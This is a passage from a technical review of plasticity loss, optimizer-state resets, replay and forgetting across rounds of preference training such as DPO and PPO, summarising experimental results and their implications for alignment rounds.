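Gradient descent doesn't track a second moment, so stale step sizes can't explain the gap in the first column. In another experiment, Ash and Adams supplied CIFAR-10 images 1,000 at a time and reinitialised Adam at every stage. The gap still appeared, and it grew as more images arrived. Resetting the optimizer therefore did not close the gap, but they never ran the experiment with Adam's state kept between stages, so it can't show whether that would have been better or worse.

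A few passes over the first half of the data were enough to make warm-started networks perform worse than new ones. Some learning rates and batch sizes closed the gap, but those networks caught up by forgetting the first stage of training. They took about as long to train as new networks, and their final weights correlated little with the weights they started from.

Ash and Adams's remedy, shrink and perturb, changes every weight before each stage:

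$$\theta \leftarrow \lambda\theta + p, \qquad p \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1.$$

With $\lambda = 0.6$ and a little noise, the networks matched the accuracy of fresh ones and trained much faster. Ash and Adams attribute this to a better balance between the gradients from old and new images. A warm-started network already fits the old images, so nearly all the gradient comes from the new ones. Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident about everything, which raises the old images' gradients again while mostly preserving the network's predictions.

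Resetting Adam would not correct such an imbalance, because Adam rescales the step for each weight, not the contribution of each example. In iterative DPO, resetting the reference model would correct it by making all pairs count equally again. Without that reset, new pairs with a margin near zero would count about ten times as much as old pairs that ended the last round at a margin of 3.

The accuracy gap may not carry over to alignment. When Ash and Adams trained a network on one dataset and then on a small part of another, the warm start often beat a fresh start, and the advantage tended to shrink or reverse only as the second dataset grew. For a pretrained language model, 12,000 preference pairs are an extremely small second dataset.

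### Heavy reuse of early data

Nikishin and colleagues reset layers and optimizer statistics together in their main experiments, but tested each reset separately in an appendix. They trained agents to control simulated robots from camera images on four tasks, with ten resets during training. Resetting only Adam's statistics made no difference to learning. Re-initialising the last layers while keeping the old statistics gave almost the full benefit of resetting both.

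They attribute this to how quickly Adam's averages update. The slower average, the second moment, needs about 1,000 updates, which is a small part of a long robot-control run but two thirds of a 1,500-step alignment round. The resets also came at fixed intervals rather than at a change of objective, when the old statistics would be most misleading. The result is good evidence that clearing Adam's state does not cure primacy bias, but weaker evidence that it has no effect at a round boundary.

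The value of resetting the weights depended on how often the agent reused its data. The next table gives scores for soft actor-critic, averaged over the middle half of all runs.

| Updates per step in the environment | With weight resets | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 401 | 500 |
| 9 | 628 | 459 |
| 32 | 651 | 301 |
| 128 | 584 | 149 |
| 256 | 520 | 39 |

At one update per step, the resets seem to have done some harm, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Preference training that uses each pair once or a few times is closer to this setting, shown in the first row, than to the others.

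These agents recovered quickly from each reset because they kept all or much of their past experience. When Nikishin and colleagues deleted that experience as well, the agent had to learn almost from scratch. A developer who resets weights between alignment rounds and trains only on new pairs would similarly have no data for relearning the earlier preferences.

### Hundreds or thousands of tasks

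The clearest demonstrations of plasticity loss come from much longer sequences of tasks. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) taught a network to tell two kinds of object apart, then two others, and so on for thousands of tasks. Because the tasks were equally hard on average, falling accuracy meant the network was learning less well. The network reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did little better than a linear classifier, and at some learning rates it did worse.

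They used gradient descent with momentum of 0.9, so the optimizer again kept no second moment. Each task took 3,000 updates, and leftover momentum would have faded in the first 50 or so. Stale optimizer state can hardly have caused a decline that built up over six million updates. A network trained with the same optimizer also lost plasticity when they added classes to an image dataset five at a time. At first it did better than a network retrained from scratch, but after 40 classes it fell behind, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

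Dohare and colleagues trained networks on 800 versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the pixels shuffled differently. A network trained with Adam at its default settings lost plasticity faster than one trained with gradient descent, and about 60% of its units stopped responding to any input. The network got no signal when the task changed, so Adam's state carried over from each task to the next. This may have caused some of the extra loss of plasticity, but how much is unknown without a run that reset Adam at each change.

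They also varied Adam's settings for PPO, in a task where a simulated ant had to keep walking while the friction of the floor changed every two million steps. With standard settings, performance kept getting worse after the first change. With specially tuned settings, performance was much better but still declined after the first two changes. Only agents with a penalty on large weights, alone or combined with a method that re-initialises little-used units, kept most of their ability to adapt.

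### When the old state damages the weights

Lyle and colleagues found a case in which Adam's state caused the loss of plasticity. They trained a small network to memorise random labels for 5,000 digit images, replaced the labels with new random ones, and continued training from the same weights. After a few such changes, training with Adam at $\beta_2 = 0.999$ diverged. Most of the network's units became inactive, and it could no longer learn a task that a new network would solve perfectly.

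This is the overshoot that the formulas predict when gradients jump. The network had memorised the old labels, so its gradients were tiny, and the new labels made them large at once. Lyle and colleagues fixed the problem by lowering $\beta_2$ to 0.9 and adding 0.001 to the second moment before taking the square root. The first change alone puts a firm limit on Adam's steps, because $\beta_1$ was also 0.9. The two moments then weight past gradients identically, and if $w_i$ is the weight on gradient $g_i$,

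$$m_t^2 = \Bigl(\sum_i w_i g_i\Bigr)^2 \le \Bigl(\sum_i w_i\Bigr)\sum_i w_i g_i^2 \le v_t.$$

The first moment cannot exceed the square root of the second, so when the step counter has already run for a while, no step can exceed the learning rate, however suddenly the gradients grow. The second change, adding 0.001 under the square root, would not suit a large language model. If a typical weight has a gradient of about $2 \times 10^{-5}$, the change would cut its steps to less than a thousandth of the learning rate.

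The same formulas imply that a full reset at each change of labels should also have prevented the overshoot. But a reset may not repair damage that has already happened. In separate experiments on simple reinforcement learning problems, Lyle and colleagues found that resetting only the optimizer state did not improve plasticity, whereas re-initialising the last layer did. The timing of an optimizer reset could therefore matter a great deal.

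### What changes inside the network

Researchers have proposed several reasons why trained weights become harder to train, and stale optimizer moments could contribute to each differently.

Many networks contain units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If a large step, such as an overshoot at a round boundary, makes a unit's input negative for every example, no gradient passes through the unit and its incoming weights stop changing. Clearing Adam's state afterwards would not revive it, because with a zero gradient the cleared optimizer would take no step. Language models mostly use smoother units, whose gradients become small without vanishing. If the old second moment is too large, a reset might help these units for a while by letting Adam take full-sized steps again.

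Weights also tend to grow during long training. Adam's step size depends on the learning rate, not the size of the weights, so if a weight doubles, each step changes it by half as much in relative terms. Dohare and colleagues add that large weights can make the loss much steeper in some directions than in others, which slows gradient descent. An overshoot may add to this growth, but the experiments without Adam show that weights can grow without one. Resetting the optimizer later can't shrink the weights.

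A third explanation concerns redundancy. Dohare and colleagues measured the effective rank of a layer, which estimates how many independent features its units provide. If $p_k$ is the $k$-th singular value of the matrix of unit outputs, divided by the sum of them all, then

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Bigr).$$

Four equally strong features give a rank of 4. If one accounts for 97% of the total and the others for 1% each, the rank is about 1.2. The rank fell under gradient descent and fell sharply under Adam in the digit task. Stale moments could lower it by inactivating units, though none of these studies tested that directly. Clearing the moments doesn't change any unit's output, so the rank wouldn't recover until further training changed the weights.

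Lyle and colleagues favour a fourth explanation, that the loss becomes too sharply curved for new tasks. They started two copies of a network from the same weights, then moved one by gradient descent and the other in random directions, using steps of equal length. The sharpest curvature grew much faster under gradient descent, and the gradients of different examples began to conflict. This happened without Adam, so again stale moments aren't necessary for the problem to appear. A reset could still help if the old second moment is too small for the sharper loss, because clearing it removes the oversized steps. But the curvature would remain, and the network would still have to learn with small steps.

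None of the simpler measures reliably indicates plasticity. Lyle and colleagues found that across 128 agents, weight size, weight rank, feature rank and the number of inactive units each correlated with better plasticity in some problems and worse plasticity in others.

### The same question in language models

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (June 2026) ran these tests on transformers with 5 million to 314 million non-embedding parameters. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens per language, then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and then discarded the copy. They measured learning by the area under the copy's validation-loss curve, with a larger area meaning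 worse learning.

At first, more training on other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese. Eventually every model got worse at it.

| Parameters | Languages trained on before learning began to worsen |
|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 |
| 12 million | 6 |
| 27 million | 16 |
| 39 million | 18 |
| 53 million | 54 |
| 83 million | 54 |
| 106 million | 62 |
| 314 million | 118 |

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues summarise these figures as $T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5}\, P^{0.83}$, where $P$ is the number of parameters and $T$ is the number of languages, counting repeats. By this formula, doubling a model's size would delay the decline by a factor of about 1.8. With only eight models, the exponent has a standard error of 0.10, so the data don't firmly rule out a delay directly proportional to size.

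They reset the optimizer and restarted the warm-up at the start of each task, and they conclude that the loss of plasticity was in the weights. They call the Vietnamese stage a task too, so they presumably did the same there, although they don't say so. Skipping the reset there would hardly matter, because with $\beta_2$ at 0.95, an inherited second moment would last only about a hundredth of each 9,537-step Vietnamese stage.

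The decline was small and gradual. Its onset is measured from the point where a model learned Vietnamese best, which can come well before the model does worse than in its first cycle. The 27-million-parameter model passed its best point after 80 billion tokens but didn't fall below its first-cycle performance until 320 billion. The score also combines a worse starting loss with slower progress, so it may partly reflect a loss of useful knowledge from other languages.

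The three smallest models also lost plasticity when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, though the 27-million-parameter model took until 475 billion tokens to fall below its starting point. The task never changed in this training, so there was no boundary at which Adam's statistics would suddenly become outdated.

The internal measurements were as inconsistent as in the smaller networks. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive. The 12-million-parameter model had the most severe decline, but its share of nearly inactive units did not increase after the fifth cycle. In the 106-million-parameter model, the average weight shrank for a dozen cycles after learning had begun to worsen.

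### Partial resets of the weights

If the problem is in the weights, a remedy has to change them without destroying what they encode. McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, pull each unit's incoming weights $W_i$ part of the way towards newly drawn random values $\xi_i$:

$$W_i \leftarrow (1-r_i)W_i + r_i\,\xi_i, \qquad r_i = \rho\,\min\bigl(2\sigma(-\kappa(u_i - 1)),\, 1\bigr).$$

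Here $u_i$ is the unit's recent gradient size divided by the average for its layer, and $\rho$ is the maximum pull. With $\kappa = 16$, as in their experiments, a unit with below-average gradients gets the full pull, one 10% above average gets about a third of it, and one 50% above average gets almost none. They also shrink the unit's outgoing weights by the same fraction.

On a version of the walking-ant task with 20 friction levels, this method was the only one whose agents never collapsed in 15 runs of 400 million steps, where a collapse meant a lasting drop of at least 8,000 points. With a threshold of 10,000 points, two methods that fully re-initialise weak units had no collapses either. On a sequence of simplified Atari games, this method's final score was 52.3, compared with 15.0 for the next best method and 1.9 for plain Adam. However, the Atari results come from five runs and varied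 widely.

Pulling a language model towards random weights would erase some of its pretraining. After DPO, the pull could also be strongest on the units that encode the best-learned preferences, because those preference pairs produce the smallest gradients.

Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Forget Forgetting*, pull weights towards the previous task's model instead. Early in each new task, they rank the weights by the product of Adam-style first and second moments, keep the top 20% as they are, and move the rest halfway back to their values in the previous model. They then average the weights over the remaining training.

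Researchers who measured retention and new learning together found that image classifiers forgot less but reached lower accuracy on new classes when more old images were stored for replay. With full access to old data, a network that continued from its earlier weights reduced its training loss more slowly than one re-initialised before each task. Plasticity loss may not explain all of the lower accuracy on new classes, because new examples make up a smaller share of each batch when there are more old ones.

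The partial reset did little without averaging. With 80 stored images per class, accuracy was 63.8% with replay alone, 63.4% with the reset added, 65.0% with averaging added and 66.5% with both. Cho and colleagues also fine-tuned an instruction-trained Llama model on eight tasks in sequence. There, the combined method did better than several ways of merging models, provided they stored more than a fifth of the old data. Those were final scores over all the tasks, so they don't show whether the gain came from remembering old tasks or learning new ones.

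### How far alignment rounds move a model

Alignment rounds are mild compared with most of these experiments. Adam normally moves a weight by at most about the learning rate per step, so the learning rate times the number of steps gives a rough upper limit on movement. For the 314-million-parameter model, trained at a learning rate of 0.001, this limit had reached about 1,100 when learning began to worsen. Three DPO rounds of 1,500 steps each at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ would reach 0.002, about half a million times less. Even at a learning rate a hundred times higher, the limit would be about 5,000 times smaller than the model's. An overshoot at the boundary between rounds would barely change this comparison if it less than doubled the total movement.

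Alignment also involves few rounds, and Dohare and colleagues note that plasticity loss "may not occur at all for small numbers of tasks". In several of their experiments, performance rose before it fell.

Gradual change may also protect a network from losing plasticity. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) proves that gradient descent can follow a moving minimum, however large the total change, as long as each change is small enough and training converges before the next. The proof requires the loss to be bowl-shaped around the minimum. DPO often doesn't satisfy this, because its loss has no minimum on pairs with consistent labels. Dohare and colleagues still found plasticity loss under slow change, in a regression problem whose inputs changed one bit at a time, but their network had only five hidden units and could not fit the target exactly.

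The comparison of movement leaves out pretraining, which uses far more steps and much higher learning rates than alignment. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the formula of Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens. They note that Springer and colleagues found in 2025 that models of this size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the size Fu and Xue used for DPO, the formula gives about 4.5 trillion tokens, which some developers of small models now exceed. That estimate is an extrapolation to a model ten times larger than any Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues studied.

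A model could therefore begin its first alignment round with reduced plasticity. Comparing it later with the model from before that round would not reveal the loss, because both models would have it. No choice about the optimizer between rounds would remove it. To detect it, an experimenter would have to train checkpoints from earlier in pretraining on the same preference data, each with a fresh optimizer.

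## Whether earlier alignment survives later preference training

Three DPO rounds change a model's weights far less than the long training runs that cause plasticity loss. But the first round alters the model's behaviour with only a small change to the weights, so a later round could undo that with an equally small change. Several groups have tested for this by training a model on one set of preferences, then on another, and scoring it on the first set again. They usually found some forgetting and could often reduce it. None of them compared keeping the optimizer state with resetting it.

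### Two collections of summaries

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *CPPO*, tested this with RLHF. They split a dataset of Reddit posts and human judgements of summaries into two parts, one with posts about relationships and the other with posts on 28 other subjects, such as books, travel and cooking. They trained a small GPT-2 model to summarise posts from the first part, then trained it on the second without access to the earlier data. A much larger model, trained on all the human judgements, scored the summaries.

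The table shows how far the score on relationship posts fell during the second stage. A negative number means that it rose.

| Method in the second stage | Drop in score |
|---|---|
| PPO, with a reward model trained further on the new judgements | 0.144 |
| PPO, with a reward model protected against forgetting | 0.080 |
| The same, plus an equal penalty on changes to any weight | 0.062 |
| The same, plus elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | 0.040 |
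| PPO, with both models retrained on all the data | 0.061 |
| CPPO | −0.161 |

These losses are small relative to the gain from the first stage of PPO, which had raised the score from about 1.50 to 2.63. The largest drop in the table cancels 13% of that gain, and the next largest cancels 7%.

The two plain PPO runs differ only in the reward model. The reward model's accuracy on the old judgements fell from 74.4% to 69.7% without protection and to 72.0% with it. Nearly half of the forgetting in the unprotected run therefore came from a change in the reward PPO was optimizing, which resetting the policy's optimizer could not have prevented.

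Some of the remaining drop may not be forgetting. The policy retrained on both parts had all the old data and still lost 0.061. Zhang and colleagues attribute that policy's weak results to the instability of PPO. The difference between 0.061 and 0.080 is about as large as the variation they report for each figure.

Their own method, CPPO, adds a penalty for changing the log-probability of a response $x$ from its value under the previous policy:

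$$\bigl(\log \pi_\theta(x) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(x)\bigr)^2.$$

CPPO also weights each response. If a response is both likely and highly rated, CPPO strengthens both the penalty and the learning signal. If it is highly rated but unlikely, CPPO strengthens the learning signal and relaxes the penalty so that the policy can move towards it. CPPO reduces both for responses that are unlikely and poorly rated. With this method, the second stage improved summaries of relationship posts. Both stages taught the same skill on different subjects, which makes the improvement less surprising.

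When the researchers removed the penalty but kept the weights on learning, the drop was 0.142. An equal penalty on every response reduced it to 0.051. The model trained without the penalty also learned much less in the first stage, scoring 2.01 compared with 3.18 for the full method, so the penalty seems to stabilise training as well as protect old behaviour.

CPPO's advantage over PPO almost disappeared in a larger model. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on three groups of Reddit forums, chosen so that a reward model trained on one group did badly on the others. On a scale from 0 to 1, average forgetting was 0.020 with PPO and 0.016 with CPPO, while the reported variation across three seeds was around 0.03 for both. Average forgetting was 0.003 when the model was retrained on all the data.

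### Three different preference tasks

In *COPR*, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2025) used tasks that differ more than summarising posts about cooking and summarising posts about relationships. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model first on conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, then on Reddit summaries, and finally on completing film reviews in a positive tone. A separate preference model scored each task from 0 to 1, and they measured forgetting as the average drop from each task's best earlier score.

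| Method | Average forgetting | Average final score | Final score on the first task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on preferred responses | 0.043 | 0.720 | 0.772 |
| The same, with EWC | 0.013 | 0.736 | 0.792 |
| CPPO | 0.031 | 0.742 | 0.821 |
| DPO, replaying 5% of earlier pairs | 0.024 | 0.758 | 0.828 |
| COPR | 0.019 | 0.778 | 0.866 |

Supervised training with EWC forgot the least, but it had learned less of the first task to begin with, and after all three stages it was still worse at that task than DPO or COPR. Comparing optimizer carry-over with a full reset could mislead in the same way if one branch learned less in the first round, which is a good reason to split the branches only after that round ends.

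COPR, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, gives the model a fixed target for each prompt instead of a margin to keep widening. For a set of ranked responses, the target probability of response $y$ is

$$P^*_t(y) = \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)\, e^{A(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{t-1}(y' \mid x)\, e^{A(y')/\beta}},$$

where $\pi_{t-1}$ is the policy from the previous stage and $A(y)$ is a bounded score that rises with the response's rank. The method stores these targets for a sample of old prompts. In later stages, it penalises the model for moving further from them than it was at the start, and it raises the penalty for as long as the model exceeds that limit.

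Most of the reduction in forgetting came from having old data in any form. Forgetting was 0.056 without the stored targets, 0.025 with ordinary replay in their place, and 0.019 with the full method. Holding the strength of the penalty constant gave 0.028, slightly worse than ordinary replay.

The results don't show how much a model forgets under DPO without replay, since every DPO run used replay. They also don't show whether the model still refused harmful requests. The first dataset covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, but the table gives a single score for it, so better advice could offset lost refusals. The score could also fall because of something like the leakage that Ruscio and colleagues measured, in which a model still ranks the old answers correctly but no longer produces them.

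Most methods limit the average safety loss from fine-tuning. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) instead proposes limiting how often fine-tuning makes a model less safe. In its experiments, this led to fewer regressions than weighted or constrained training based on averages. A study of alignment rounds could similarly count the prompts that a model stops refusing after each round.

### Why training in sequence can fail

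Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) proved in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* that training on one objective and then another can leave a model well short of the best compromise between the two, however long each stage lasts. Their theorem covers DPO followed by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses. They have only experimental results for the opposite order, which is the usual one in practice.

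The proof treats the model as a softmax over fixed features,

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\theta^\top \phi_{y,x})}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\theta^\top \phi_{y',x})},$$

where $\phi_{y,x}$ describes a response and its prompt, and training changes only $\theta$. This would be accurate for a language model if a developer trained only its last layer. Both losses are then convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Any shortfall comes from training in sequence.

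To show that a shortfall can occur, Fernando and colleagues constructed an example with a single parameter, one preference pair and one supervised example. The losses simplify to

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = \log\bigl(1+e^{\theta/2+5}\bigr), \qquad L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \log\bigl(1+e^{-\theta/2}\bigr).$$

DPO always pushes $\theta$ down and supervised training always pushes it up. If both losses matter equally, the best value of $\theta$ is $-5$, where each loss is 2.58.

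Suppose training starts with DPO at $\theta = 0$. As $\theta$ falls past $-10$, the DPO gradient fades because the model has learned the pair. Supervised training then begins where its gradient is at full strength. Given as many steps as DPO, supervised training takes $\theta$ back to zero or beyond. At zero, the average of the two losses is 2.85, and it rises as $\theta$ increases.

Longer stages make the result worse. If the learning rate times the number of steps is 1,000 in each stage, the formulas imply that $\theta$ falls to about $-21$ and then climbs to about 11, where the average loss is 5.2. Extra DPO training gives little protection. The gradient is small by the end of a stage, so the last steps hardly move $\theta$, while the first steps of the next stage move it quickly.

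Joint training avoids this. At each step, the developer uses DPO with probability $\lambda$, which sets DPO's importance, and supervised training otherwise. With a learning rate proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, the expected distance from the best compromise shrinks at least as fast as $\log T/\sqrt{T}$.

The theorem proves that some datasets cause the problem, but not how often real ones do. The two gradients in the example point in opposite directions, whereas Bhandari and colleagues found that the gradients of two preference objectives were nearly at right angles, so real conflicts may be milder. A large network also has many more parameters than the example, so it may be able to satisfy both objectives at once. The proof uses plain gradient descent, which has no moments to keep or reset, so it shows that a later stage can erase the effect of an earlier one without any stale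 optimizer state.

Fernando and colleagues then compared the approaches in real models by training low-rank adapters for Pythia (1 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion). When Pythia went through DPO first, it ended up biased towards the supervised objective, even after five passes of DPO and one of supervised training.

When Llama 3 had supervised training first and preference training second, a GPT-4 Turbo judge rated its responses above the dataset's reference responses in 57% to 66% of cases, depending on how the passes were divided. When the two kinds of training alternated at random, the figure was 86% to 88%. Accuracy on a general knowledge test hardly differed, at about 73% for sequential training and 73% to 76% for alternation.

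It isn't clear that forgetting explains the gap in win rates. DPO came last in these sequential runs, so no later training could have weakened its effects. GPT-4 wrote the supervised examples, and the judge may have favored a style that the model learned from them and then partly lost during DPO. Overtraining in the sequential runs could also explain some of the gap, because only the joint runs stopped once both losses reached a target level.

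### Replaying old preference pairs

Joint training requires the old data to be available throughout. Replay needs less of it, mixing only some old pairs into each new round. *COPR* (2024), an earlier version of the COPR paper, argues that replay works poorly with DPO. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin between the preferred and rejected responses widens, so each replay pushes an old pair further apart, and the model overfits the few pairs stored for replay.

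Zhang and colleagues found signs of this. Under DPO with replay, the gap between the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses in the replay memory grew from task to task. The generated text also became more repetitive, with about 42% of two-word sequences distinct, compared with 66% for COPR and 69% for text written by people.

Replaying old pairs should carry a higher risk of overfitting after a reference reset, because pairs the model has already learned well regain their full weight in the gradient. That added weight also makes replay more effective at preventing forgetting.

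In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how much replay helps in iterative DPO. They started with Zephyr (7 billion parameters) and a version of Llama 3 (8 billion), both already trained with one round of DPO on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. In each further round, the model generated 16 responses to every prompt. They ranked these by how much DPO had already raised each response's log-probability relative to the reference model, with a correction for length, and paired the best with the worst. Their method, DICE, mixes these new pairs with pairs from the first round and uses the latest policy as the reference.

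The table shows each model's best result over two rounds, as a win rate in percent against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for response length. Before these rounds, Zephyr scored 12.7 and Llama 3 scored 18.2.

| Share of first-round pairs | Zephyr | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.9 | 26.9 |
| 10% | not tested | 27.6 |
| 25% | 17.9 | 24.8 |
| 50% | 20.7 | 23.6 |
| 75% | 16.9 | 22.6 |
| 100% | 13.4 | 22.5 |

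The best mixtures beat training without replay by only 1.8 and 0.6 points, and Chen and colleagues chose the replay shares using this same benchmark. On a second benchmark of harder technical questions, the same mixtures gained 0.8 points for Zephyr, well within the margin of error, and nothing for Llama 3. Too much replay clearly hurt performance.

Replay made little difference to Zephyr until the second of these rounds. After the first, the model scored 19.0 with half its pairs replayed and 18.9 without replay. After the second, it scored 20.7 with replay but did not improve further without it, as we would expect if replay were limiting a gradual loss. In a third round, scores fell despite replay, to 14.0 for Zephyr and from 27.6 to 20.6 for Llama 3. The researchers suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed.

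A second round of training on only first-round pairs also failed to preserve Zephyr's score, which ended at about 5%, far below its starting point. The result was similar whether the reference model stayed fixed (5.0%) or was updated to the latest policy (4.6%).

These benchmarks measure general quality and don't test first-round preferences separately, so a model could lose some of those preferences while its overall win rate rose. DICE is good evidence that a moderate amount of replay does no harm and may help a second round, but it doesn't measure retention directly.

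### Staying close to the earlier model

A developer without access to old data can instead penalise changes from the previous model. The penalty can apply to the model's outputs, as in CPPO, or to its weights. Weight penalties are more useful to compare with Adam, because some treat all weights alike and others penalise changes to important weights more heavily.

In the summary experiments, an equal penalty on all weight changes reduced the drop from 0.080 to 0.062, and EWC, which penalizes changes to important weights more heavily, reduced it to 0.040. In Zhang and colleagues' supervised runs on three tasks, the equal penalty reduced forgetting from 0.043 to 0.024, and EWC reduced it to 0.013. Weighting the penalty by importance therefore removed a third to a half of the forgetting that remained under the equal penalty.

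Adam's second moment protects weights less than EWC does, so these results are a generous estimate of how much carry-over could help when the old second moment is accurate. They don't cover cases where the old second moment is too small, which makes the steps too large.

Averaging the weights of different models is another way to stay close to earlier behaviour. Fernando and colleagues' adaptive model averaging trains separately on preferences and supervised examples, then combines the resulting models. The original version has to hold three sets of weights, and they note that it is unclear how the averaging coefficients relate to the best compromise. Averaging weights during training also helped slightly in Cho and colleagues' image experiments.

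### What the optimizer could have contributed

None of these studies appears to report whether the researchers rebuilt the optimizer between stages, but the length of a stage limits how much optimizer state from the previous one could have affected training. The last column below assumes that the researchers kept that state and that $\beta_2$ was 0.999. Only Zhang and colleagues report this value, for CPPO.

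| Study | Steps in a later stage | Learning rate at the boundary | Old second moment left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPO, by Zhang and colleagues | 25,600 | Constant (a cosine schedule with equal starting and final values) | 0% |
| Llama 3 runs by Fernando and colleagues | About 1,500 to 4,500 | Same setting for all training, restart not stated | 22% to 1% |
| DICE, by Chen and colleagues | 300 | Constant, after a new 50-step warm-up | 74% |

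The COPR paper seems to give neither the optimizer's treatment nor the learning-rate schedule.

In the CPPO experiments, ordinary PPO became unstable about 7,000 steps into the second stage. That was too late for inherited optimizer statistics to be the direct cause, since the old second moment would have almost vanished within the first fifth of the stage. A jump in the learning rate can't explain the instability either, because the schedule started and ended at the same value.

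DICE is the only case in which the choice between resetting and keeping Adam's state could have affected the whole round. Suppose that every pair had ended the previous round at a margin of 3, as in the earlier example of a reference reset, and that the gradients then stayed at their new size. If Adam's state had carried over with $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the steps would have been 4.2 times the learning rate when warm-up ended and still 1.9 times at step 300. After a full reset, they would have matched the learning rate once warm-up was over. The true difference would be smaller, because real margins are more varied and grow again during a round. But two laboratories repeating DICE could still get noticeably different amounts of forgetting if only one saved Adam's state.

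There is good evidence that later preference training erodes earlier alignment, though the effect was often small in these experiments and sometimes hard to separate from unstable training. The explanations supported by evidence are a drifting reward model, old data missing from the new round, and conflicting objectives. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) similarly traces the loss of safety in fine-tuning to dataset similarity, context overlap, and the shape of the alignment loss function. All of these factors would remain after a full optimizer reset. The reset could change how fast a round erodes earlier behaviour, but no measurement here shows that it contributes to the erosion.

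## Whether early rounds fix preferences or block later feedback

Repeated rounds can fail in ways other than forgetting. An early preference could persist or grow beyond what anyone wants, or the model could gradually stop benefiting from new feedback. Researchers have seen signs of both, but the training data and the reference policy usually explain them at least as well as damaged weights or stale optimizer state.

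### A trait that grows from cycle to cycle

Roe and colleagues first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 100 preference pairs that favoured a trait. Each later cycle used 40, 80, 120 or 160 new pairs. They tested four traits with DPO and scored each on 12 prompts. They counted a trait as amplified only if its score in the fourth cycle or later had risen by 15 points since the end of the first cycle.

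When the weights carried over, superstitious optimism grew in every run with at least 80 pairs per cycle, at all five values of DPO's $\beta$ from 0.025 to 0.4. A mystical, effusive tone also grew strongly and misanthropy moderately, but a tendency to give harmful advice hardly grew. Trait scores in the early cycles were very close to the initial model's, so a difference the judge could barely detect was enough to start the growth.

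Amplification sometimes made the models less coherent. The judge's coherence scores for superstitious optimism mostly stayed high, but dropped sharply in three runs that combined many pairs with a small $\beta$. In one example, coherence fell only a little, while the average sentence became far shorter by the fourth cycle. The models usually did not settle on a single stock reply. The range of plausible next words widened as the trait grew, and narrowed only in the three runs that lost coherence.

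Restarting each cycle from the initial model prevented almost all of this growth. The one exception, which used a constant learning rate and 600 pairs per cycle, showed only a slight rise, according to an appendix. Raising the learning rate up to thirtyfold produced little amplification and mostly incoherent text.

Keeping the weights isn't enough to amplify a trait. In a related test, Roe and colleagues repeatedly trained a model on its own documents without restarting it and found no clear amplification. With DPO, the rejected responses came from the initial model, so every cycle rewarded whatever distinguished the latest model from it, including the trait. Traits also grew when the rejected responses came from the model two cycles back.

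The result is therefore evidence that repeated feedback compounds, but not that early preferences resist later feedback, because every cycle trained the model toward more of the trait, and the trait increased. To test for lock-in, an experimenter could swap the preferred and rejected responses after several cycles, count how many pairs it takes to remove the trait, and compare that with the count for a model that acquired the same amount of the trait in a single cycle.

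The reference policy may matter as much as the weights. Suppose that the weights had persisted but the initial model $\pi_0$ had remained the reference. If the preferred responses come from the latest model $\pi_{j-1}$ and the rejected ones from $\pi_0$, the average margin at the start of a cycle is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \beta\,\bigl(D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{j-1}\,\|\,\pi_0) + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_{j-1})\bigr).$$

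Each $D_{\text{KL}}$ is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a non-negative measure of how much two distributions differ. The further the model has moved from the initial model, the larger the starting margin and the weaker the gradient. If the two divergences add up to 20 and $\beta$ is 0.1, a typical pair starts at a margin of 2, where the factor $\sigma(-\Delta)$ is 0.12 instead of 0.5. A fixed reference should therefore slow the amplification. Roe and colleagues did not run this condition, which would have separated the two effects.

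### How much optimizer state could have survived

The description of DPO training gives Adam's settings but does not specify whether its state carried over from one cycle to the next. With batches of two and one pass over the data, a cycle lasted 20 to 80 steps. If the state did carry over, the old second moment, at $\beta_2 = 0.95$, would have a weight of 36% after 20 steps and 2% after 80, and the old first moment would have a weight of 12% after 20 steps and almost none after 80. With 20-step cycles, statistics from two cycles earlier would still count for 13% of the second moment.

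Even so, carrying over the optimizer state would have changed the step sizes very little. In the extreme case where gradients jump from near zero to a steady new value, a step taken with the old state at $\beta_2 = 0.95$ never exceeds the learning rate by more than 10%, and the first eight steps are smaller than the learning rate. Over 20 steps at a constant learning rate, a weight would move about 19 times the learning rate with the old state and 20 times after a full reset.

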